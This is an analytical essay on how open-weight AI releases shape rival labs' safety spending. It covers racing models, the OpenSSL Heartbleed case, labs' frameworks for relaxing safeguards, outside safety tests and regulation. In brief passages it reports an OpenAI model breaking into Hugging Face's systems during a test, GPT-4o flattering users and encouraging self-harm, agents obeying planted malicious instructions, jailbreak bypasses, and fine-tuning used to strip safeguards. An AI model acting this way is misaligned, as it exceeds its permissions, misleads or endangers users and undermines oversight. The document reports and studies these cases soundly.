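A free release can affect how much rival labs spend on safety by giving them safety work they would otherwise have paid for and by changing how hard they have to compete. Most of what economists and AI researchers know about these effects comes from theory. The most detailed real example is from ordinary software, where much of the internet uses a free encryption library called OpenSSL.

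### When one lab's safety work protects others

A lab that teaches its chatbot to give correct drug doses mainly helps its own customers, but if it publishes a better way to test chatbots, every other lab can use the method for free. Economists call such work a public good and expect people to supply too little of it, because each would rather use what others have paid for.

How serious the shortage becomes depends on how separate efforts combine, as Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied the idea to computer systems, whose reliability can depend on everyone's total effort, the best single effort or the weakest.

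Suppose a rival lab gains 20*x* − *x*² from a safety level of *x*, and each unit of effort costs it 8. On its own, it would choose a level of 6, where one more unit is worth what it costs. It would gain 84 and pay 48, for a net gain of 36. Now suppose a leading lab supplies 4 units of safety work with its release.

| What determines safety | Rival's effort | Safety level | Rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
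| Rival's effort alone (no release) | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Total effort | 2 | 6 | 68 |
| Best single effort | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| Weakest effort | 4 | 4 | 32 |

If the labs' safety efforts are summed, the rival adds 2 units of its own to the leading lab's 4. It spends less than it would without the release, but total safety stays at 6.

If only the best effort counts, the rival would have to pay for all 6 units itself to raise safety from 4 to 6. That would leave it with 36, when it can have 64 for nothing, so it stops spending and safety falls to 4. The rival stops as soon as the leading lab supplies more than 2 units, a third of what the rival would have chosen. In the search experiments with hidden gems, a middling find similarly stopped people from looking for a better one.

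If only the weakest effort counts, the rival matches the leading lab's 4 units because it gains nothing by exceeding them. If the leading lab had supplied 8, the rival would have stopped at 6.

The example holds the leading lab's effort fixed. Hirshleifer found that when everyone can choose their effort, the shortage is milder under the weakest-effort rule than when efforts add up, because nobody can rely on someone else to do the work. The shortage is worse when only the best effort counts. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory. Participants moved in sequence, as in a release, where rivals can see what the leading lab has published before they decide.

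Real safety work can resemble any of the three cases. Looking for flaws in a shared model is close to the first case, because ten testers usually find more flaws than one tester does, although some of their findings overlap.

Developing a safety method is closer to the second case. Once someone has published a good system for filtering dangerous material out of training data, other labs have little use for a worse one. But nobody knows in advance which method will work, so extra attempts still have value. If three labs each have an independent 40% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. If two of them drop their own research because a release looks good enough, that chance falls to 40%.

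Preventing misuse is often closest to the third case, because a criminal can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. Users of an open-weight model can remove some of its safeguards, so it may end up with far less protection than its developer paid for. A rival whose model is no more capable than the open one therefore prevents little crime by guarding it closely. A lab can still prevent harm if its model has dangerous abilities that no free model has, and even a lab without that lead may want safeguards to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

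### A model of a race

The three cases leave out competition, which can make safety work costly even when nobody else supplies it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this pressure from five premises:

- Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's safety matters.
- Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
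- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose.

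When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.6. The formula gives a safety level of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which leaves the leader with a score of 0.3. The runner-up could beat that only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to undercut. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

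A release could change the lead in either direction. In the table, a third team has a capability of 0.2.

| Situation | Lead over the next team | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The release lifts the runner-up to 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The release makes the runner-up quit | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

The last row assumes that the third team learns nothing from the release. In practice, a release could drive some teams out of the race and narrow the gap between the others.

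The effect of labs quitting also depends on which ones quit. If capabilities and enmity both have a maximum of 1, the formulas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give an average chance of disaster of 83% with five teams and 67% with two, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. Those averages treat all the teams as alike, but a free model is most likely to drive out the labs furthest behind. When the weakest of five teams quits, the gap between the first two stays the same. In this model, the exit of a company like 01.AI would do little to relieve the pressure on the leader to spend less on safety.

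By the same reasoning, a release by a strong follower does limited harm, because its free model mostly helps teams behind it. The leader's position changes only if the runner-up is one of those teams or learns something useful from the release.

In most versions of the model, disaster is more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same maximum values, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. An open release lets rivals measure exactly how good the released AI model is, but they can already learn much of this about closed models from public benchmarks.

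These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The argument also assumes that only the first AI matters, whereas labs today sell one model after another and can lose customers over a failure. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that a team may need some safety for its AI to work in the real world at all. If, for example, each unit of safety restored half the capability it took away, the leader in the first row could choose a safety level of 1 instead of 0.5 without falling behind.

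The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator. A legal minimum can raise safety above the minimum itself. If the law required a safety level of at least 0.4, the leader in the second row, with a lead of only 0.12, could raise its safety from 0.2 to almost 0.52 and still win, because the runner-up could not legally cut its safety enough to overtake it.

### Whether a leader can afford to wait

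Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness gives everyone the same algorithms and code, so developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier. In such a close race, a leader loses its lead if it pauses to make its AI safe or accepts a safety measure that makes the AI slower or less capable. He adds that having more competitors makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

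Bostrom gives the example of safeguards that take six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI is ready. In early 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about four months on average. If open models kept improving at the same pace, a closed lab that paused for six months to add safeguards would fall behind a free model before it finished. But Bostrom was discussing developers who continuously publish their code, algorithms and ideas. A lab that publishes only weights reveals less about how to build the next model, so it should narrow the gap between rivals less.

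A free release can leave a lab less able to pay for safety even when it doesn't make a delay more expensive. In the earlier training example, upgrading from an $80 model to a $120 one was worth $40 million a year to the lab, with or without a free model worth $60. Holding back the finished upgrade for three months therefore costs $10 million either way. But the free model cuts the lab's yearly revenue with the upgrade from $120 million to $60 million, so the delay takes twice as large a share of it. If the free model cannot do half the customers' new jobs, the delay costs more, at $17.5 million.

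Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outside experts can work on the safety of systems they can examine. They may help more with safety than with capability, because developers can easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe but soon find out from tests what it can do. Outsiders may also care more about safety because it is a public good. And if developers expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the racing model, this would lower enmity.

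He concluded that openness about science and code would probably make very advanced AI harder to control, but called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) also considered which aspects of AI research should be open. She noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about the answer and that many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power.

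Safety is harder to separate from capability in a model's weights than in a paper. A lab can publish a test for deception without publishing the model it tested, but releasing the weights shares both the model's abilities and its safety training.

### Safety as something to sell

A free model may also push rivals to spend more on safety. A rival that can no longer charge much for capability alone must offer something else. Banks and hospitals might pay for a model that leaks less data, makes fewer dangerous mistakes or comes from a company they trust.

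Suppose a free model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a customer an accident that costs $50,000. The average loss is $50 a year. An otherwise identical rival model with half the risk is worth $25 a year more to each customer. If 200,000 customers will pay that, the rival takes in $5 million a year, enough to cover $4 million of safety work.

Small changes can make the same work unprofitable:

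- **Customers cannot check the claim.** If they give it only half its value, the rival can charge $12.50 and takes in $2.5 million.
- **Other people suffer most of the harm.** If customers bear only $20,000 of each $50,000 loss, the lower risk is worth $10 to them and brings in $2 million.
- **Someone sells a cheap substitute.** If a screening program makes the free model equally safe for $5 a year, the rival can charge only $5 and takes in $1 million.

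Independent tests could help with the first problem, and laws that make a model's users pay for the harm they cause could help with the second. The argument therefore works best for harms such as data leaks, which customers notice and suffer themselves. It works badly when a model helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are not customers and the user may want the help.

Selling safety could also make the field more varied, because each lab would want a safeguard that its competitors lack. But a lab that earns money from a better safeguard has a reason to keep it secret, which would conflict with Bostrom's clearest recommendation, that developers share their safety techniques.

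Arcee AI's trouble finding investors for an American alternative to Chinese models is only weak evidence about demand for safety, because where a model was made is a separate question from how safe it is.

### How OpenSSL came to depend on a few people

OpenSSL encrypts data, such as passwords and card numbers, as it travels between a browser and a website. Volunteers released the first version in December 1998. Companies that used it did not have to write their own encryption code, which is hard to get right. By 2014 it was part of popular web server software and the default encryption library on Android, which shipped on more than a billion devices that year.

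Very few people looked after OpenSSL. According to Ericson's *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, it had fewer than ten regular contributors and one and a half maintainers before April 2014. Walden (2020) reports in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* that it had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 open issues. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, said it had one full-time employee and needed at least half a dozen, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

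OpenSSL's developers also sold their services, but most customers wanted a particular feature or help with a problem. Hardly anyone paid for code review or routine maintenance. This is the weakness in the argument that customers will pay for safety. A company that paid for a review would have protected its competitors as much as itself.

In March 2012 OpenSSL released a version with a serious flaw, later named Heartbleed. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that the flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory,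 which could include passwords or the secret keys that protect the site.

The code was public, but two years passed before anyone reported the flaw. A Google employee found it in March 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently less than two weeks later. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that it affected 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites. They found no evidence of attacks before the announcement on 7 April, but attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within a day. The 500 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours, but 3% of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

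Efforts to find flaws add up, so the worked example would predict that each user spends less but safety doesn't fall. This depends on each user knowing what the others have done. If the rival in the example believes the leading lab supplied 4 units when it supplied only 1, it still adds 2, and total safety is 3 instead of 6. Many companies may have assumed that others were checking OpenSSL. Rivals that build on an open-weight model could make the same mistake, especially since developers' technical reports contain little about their safety work.

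### Money and new versions after Heartbleed

In the first week after the announcement, OpenSSL received about $9,000 in donations, mostly from individuals. Large companies then pooled money through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation set up to support free software that the internet depends on. The foundation's announcement, *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and eight other companies as founding backers. OpenForum Europe puts the initial fund at almost $4 million from 19 companies, or about $200,000 each. In May the Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. Other donations paid for two more developers.

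Walden compared the project's activity afterward with its earlier trend. Recorded code changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of people making them rose from 7 a month to 21. The project also began requiring a core member to review every change and more than tripled its automated tests.

Between 2014 and 2016 the project reported 91 security flaws, about 30 a year compared with 4 a year before Heartbleed. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 had been there while companies relied on the software, so few flaws were reported before 2014 because people weren't looking hard enough. From 2017 to 2019 the rate fell to about 7 a year, and the flaws were less severe on average.

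Walden's method cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the attention Heartbleed attracted. More than half of the 554 people who contributed code afterwards did so only once, which suggests that many contributed without funding. Google also ran a free testing service that found nine of the 16 flaws for which the project recorded how they were found.

New funding and new versions of the software followed Heartbleed. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD created LibreSSL, a fork (an independent version that starts from existing code) intended to be cleaner and more secure. Google created another fork, BoringSSL, for its own products. Both teams began by removing old features.

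Both forks had causes besides Heartbleed. Mcconachie (2014), in *Heartbleed, LibreSSL, and the Importance of Implementation Diversity*, cites an OpenBSD developer who said that the real impetus was discovering OpenSSL's own memory management system. According to ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2014), Google had begun tidying its copy of OpenSSL before anyone knew about Heartbleed, and had more than 70 changes to maintain across several products. While developing its own version, Google continued to send fixes to OpenSSL and to fund both the shared initiative and OpenBSD's foundation.

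The forks made encryption software more varied, but they started from OpenSSL's code and so inherited its undiscovered flaws. They became more independent only as their developers removed or rewrote that code.

Shared software still lacks money and staff. By 2023 OpenSSL relied on a commercial company that sells support and pays consultants to develop the library (OpenSSL, 2023). OpenSSL's executive director, Caswell (2026), argues in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that open-source software needs more people to fix the flaws that AI finds. Companies are again responding together (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). In June OpenAI launched Patch the Planet to help free software projects deal with bugs, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*).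 In October an outage of many websites drew attention to PHP, free software used by nearly 70% of sites. Quintin (2026) renewed the call for funding in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

An open-weight model usually starts with a much richer owner than OpenSSL had. But a leading lab may replace its model within months, while other companies keep using the old weights with no one responsible for them any longer. The Heartbleed bug also made it easy to justify pooling money for OpenSSL, because one clear flaw had exposed many large companies at once and a short patch fixed it. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice or helps an occasional criminal may never cause such a clear, widespread failure, and its users would then have less reason to start paying for its safety.

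## What do rival labs do about safety once a release is out?

AI labs rarely publish what they spend on safety, and there seems to be no study comparing rivals' safety spending before and after an open release. The evidence is indirect and comes from the rules labs write for themselves, the tests they publish, the delays they accept and the grades outsiders give them.

One of the few published figures for the resources that safety work requires comes from OpenAI. In August 2026, it tightened the monitoring of its models during development, which takes about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

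OpenAI took these steps a month after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, when a simple racing argument would imply less caution. But OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, neither related to K3. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and its next model, Astra, showed signs of being dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI might have done either more or less if K3 had not existed.

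People inside the labs believe competition discourages caution. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories did not distinguish between pressure from open models and pressure from closed ones.

### How one release lowers the bar for the next

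A release affects rivals' safety decisions most directly by changing the baseline from which they measure marginal risk, the danger their own models add. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year without help from AI. Lab B lets its models add no more than half a percentage point. Lab A has no such limit and publishes the weights of a model that raises the chance to 3%.

Lab B now finishes an equally capable model. Compared with a world without AI, releasing it without safeguards would raise the chance by at least 2 percentage points, four times the limit, so B would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. Compared with a world where anyone can download A's model, the same release might raise the chance only from 3% to 3.1%, so B could leave out the safeguards and still obey its rule.

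Risk can also rise even if no lab is reckless. If five labs release models in turn and each adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk left by the one before, all five stay within the limit on added risk, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 1% to 3%.

Measuring every model against the same fixed starting point would prevent this drift. Anthropic does this for one threshold, on help with new biological and chemical weapons, where it compares a model with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases by other labs do not change this threshold, but they can still affect what Anthropic decides to do once a model has crossed it.

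### What the labs' own rules allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each published a framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. All four companies have allowed themselves to take competitors' actions into account.

| Company | Version | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
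| Anthropic | July 2026 | Anthropic may go ahead despite high industry-wide risk if its own models add relatively little |
| Google | February 2025 | Google's use of its own protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | The most serious category covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

OpenAI sets the most specific conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its own safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

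The last condition is easy to meet when the other developer has published its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that people have switched off external filters and fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Almost any protection on a closed model is stronger than safeguards that can be removed this way.

When OpenAI's safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough in an ordinary review, it also considers the existing risk from dangerous models that others have deployed. The conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the other developer appear only in the separate clause on adjustments, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

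Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although a footnote from October 2024 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor acted recklessly. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

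If Anthropic uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally make the decision themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

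Meta's 2025 framework needs no exception for rival releases, because it defines a model as dangerous only if the model uniquely enables a catastrophe. Once another available model enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer meets that definition. Google's wording is broader and concerns whether other companies adopt similar protections at all, so a single open release matters less.

Anthropic's footnote is older than DeepSeek's R1, so labs were already thinking about the problem before R1 came out. R1 therefore may not explain OpenAI's clause, which followed it by three months. K3 did not lead Anthropic to change its rules. The July 2026 version took effect eight days before Moonshot unveiled K3, and Anthropic still listed that version as current in early December.

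### Are the clauses reasonable?

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that a careful lab acting alone may make the world less safe. If it stops to add safeguards while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. Another argument against strict safeguards on a paid model is that they mostly inconvenience honest customers if a free model already gives criminals the same help.

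A written clause on relaxing safeguards also gives outsiders a standard to check a lab's conduct against. A lab without one might relax its safeguards anyway and tell nobody. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes as a way to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable, even if its own contribution is small.

The clauses have also drawn criticism, including when OpenAI introduced its version (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that the company deciding whether a rival has changed the situation would also save money by lowering its safeguards, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has lowered them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI never specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment" to begin with.

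Even if two models are equally capable, one may also be easier to misuse than the other. K3 is so large that few people own the hardware to run it. If a popular chatbot offered the same dangerous help without safeguards, it could reach many people who would never set up K3. A lab that compares only the two models' test scores would underestimate the risk its own model adds.

### What developers of open models test

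Under OpenAI's framework, publishing weights is a significant change that can require a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune a model if outsiders will be able to. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, as a well-funded criminal might.

The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in either area. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models from other developers, but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI gave both findings as reasons for going ahead with the release. Earlier releases by Chinese labs therefore helped to justify an American one, although gpt-oss had also passed the comparison with o3, which did not depend on them.

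The Chinese developers mostly published a different kind of test. In its July 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot used automatically generated attacks to measure how often the model refused harmful requests, and compared it with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in *Nature* that September, eight months after releasing the model. DeepSeek rated R1 without its screening system about as safe as an older version of GPT-4o, and safer with the screening system, which DeepSeek uses in its own service. Alibaba released a separate family of screening models, Qwen3Guard, the same month.

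Refusal tests are useful to a company that wants to run the model as it is. They show little about what the model could do after someone removed its tendency to refuse, which OpenAI tried to find out. A screening model protects users only if whoever runs the main model installs it.

Testing before release matters more for open models because a developer cannot correct its mistakes afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

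Some closed labs publish far more about their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to whether its models might work against people's interests in high-stakes settings. It divides the argument into separate claims, one of which is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and lists ways each could be wrong. This lets outsiders find the step they disagree with, though the report's conclusion could still be wrong.

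### Outside tests and grades

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, the most secure of those models complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The American models included gpt-oss, which has open weights, so the contrast was not simply between open and closed weights.

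CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI, so it had some interest in an unflattering result. But its findings show that labs releasing weights at about the same time can put very different amounts of effort into safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that disputed Zuckerberg's case for openness, grades companies on their safety practices. Between the two sets of grades it published in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model.

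| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− |

No company's grade fell between the two editions, and four rose. If the autumn's free models had caused rivals to abandon safety work on a large scale, some grades might have fallen. However, the institute changed some of its criteria, and the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A lab could raise its grade by publishing a better policy while cutting its safety staff.

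The companies with the best grades sell mostly closed models, while four of the five with a D or D− were known for open ones. The fifth, xAI, had mostly closed models. This pattern does not show that openness leads to worse practices, because the companies also differ in size, country and the laws they face.

### Anthropic's training delay

In the clearest recent case of a leading lab slowing down, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

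Two groups estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gave figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the forecasting group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

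| Measure | Estimated delay (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks later | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | not estimated |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

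The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods in the meantime and use them in the training run when it starts. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than 2 to 3 days. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they would apply repeatedly, but this effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only a little worse. All these estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

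It is unclear whether open models limited how long Anthropic could wait. In early December, the best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the closed frontier, so Anthropic could delay six weeks, less than half of that lead, without an open model catching up. This is consistent with a lab being able to wait only while it has time to spare, but also with Anthropic ignoring open models altogether. Amodei had not announced a longer delay when open models were further behind, so there is nothing to compare this one with.

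Closed competitors probably constrained Anthropic more than open models did, since OpenAI's best model was much closer to Anthropic's than any open model was. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than America's lead over China and would therefore require an international agreement. On that view, a few months' change in the gap between open and closed models would not determine whether the risk becomes very small.

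An open model close behind Anthropic's own could matter more to one of the company's written promises. If Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead", which it doesn't define in months. With a free model about three months behind, Anthropic might conclude that the promise had never applied, or that it had expired before a slower safety measure was ready. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

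Some critics thought the announcement showed how little restraint competition allows. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving towards a cliff in fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

Amodei believes that caution can also spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then often became more interested in the practice, and that they could also adopt safety methods Anthropic had published. This would give rivals a reason to spend more on safety after a release of safety research, though not necessarily after a release of weights. Amodei gives no figures,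 and he has an obvious interest in claiming that Anthropic improves its competitors.

### Who answers for a modified model

Labs that build on a release may do less safety work if the law assigns safety duties to someone else. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, among other duties. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

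Few companies come close to that limit. Harvey used about 220,000 processor-hours to turn K3 into its legal model, Tenet. If each processor did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would be about 8 × 10²³. A third of Epoch AI's training compute estimate for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, is 1.9 × 10²⁴, and the limit for K3 should be higher because it is a larger model. Harvey would therefore probably not count as K3's provider in the EU, though it would still have any duties that apply to legal software. If a company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. For an ordinary model, this is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which Harvey would exceed.

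The original developer may have fewer duties as well. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or restricts its use too much. R1's MIT licence should qualify, but K3's licence probably does not, because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Amazon released Ergo under its own open-weight licence, so whether Ergo qualifies depends on the terms.

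The exemption does not cover models that the EU considers a systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not the weights are public.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes a released model will usually fall far below that threshold, and the model's original developer may also fall below it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the operations in California's threshold, and Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June 2026. If both companies fall below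 the revenue threshold, neither law would require anyone to publish a safety framework for the modified model, although ordinary liability and criminal law would still apply.

Large labs face more legal pressure to keep their safety promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May that applies parts of its voluntary rules to the requirements in California and the EU. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must explain why within 30 days. A company could still lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but quietly rewriting its rules to do so would be harder.

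### How the definition of "open" affects releases

The legal definition of openness can change what labs release. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analysed a developer that chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A second company then adapts the model, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold *θ* for what counts as open and a penalty *p*, the extra compliance cost for any model below the threshold.

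Opening a model costs the developer sales and requires work, such as documentation and managing safety risks. It also improves the developer's reputation and saves it the cost of running the model for others. Qiu and colleagues show that the developer is indifferent between meeting the threshold and staying closed when:

*p* = *θ* × [*α*₀ + (*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *α*₁]

Here *α*₀ is the model's original performance, *α*₁ is its performance after adaptation, *δ* is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, *ε* is the reputational benefit of openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. If the penalty is smaller than the right-hand side, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

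With *α*₀ = *α*₁ = 1, *δ* = 0.9, *ε* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, the bracket equals 1.74. Meeting a threshold of 0.2 then costs the developer about 0.35, and meeting one of 0.4 costs about 0.70. If the penalty is 0.5, the developer meets the 0.2 threshold, but it keeps the model fully closed if the definition of "open source" is twice as strict.

The analysis has three main outcomes. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and both companies are worse off. If the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the second improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. If the original model is already strong, an effective rule mainly shifts income from the developer to the companies that adapt its model.

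Qiu and colleagues' theory hardly addresses safety. They assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a real regulator would also have to consider the dangers of more capable models. They also leave out competition between developers, so the theory cannot predict how a rival would respond to a release.

The EU's open-source exemption is likely to matter mainly for smaller models, where it saves the developer some paperwork and so works like a modest penalty, *p*, on staying closed. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk has the same main duties whether or not the model is open source, so *p* is close to zero and the exemption gives the developer almost no reason to publish the weights.

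## Do labs that build on one release share its safeguards and failures?

A company that builds on a released model, such as Kimi K3, inherits its safety training and its mistakes. The company's own training then changes more than the skill it targets, so products built on the same model can differ in which requests they refuse and which mistakes they make. Further training can easily erase some inherited traits, but others are hard to remove.

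Câmara's *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things that fine-tuning mostly leaves unchanged: a model's knowledge, token vocabulary, cultural assumptions, memorised training text and licence terms. Vocabulary affects cost because a model uses computing power for every token. With Qwen 2.5's vocabulary, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights takes about five times as many tokens in Hindi as in English, compared with three times for DeepSeek-V3's. A company that builds a Hindi chatbot on Qwen 2.5 inherits the higher cost. Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models, so he has an interest in stressing what fine-tuning cannot change.

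### Refusals change easily

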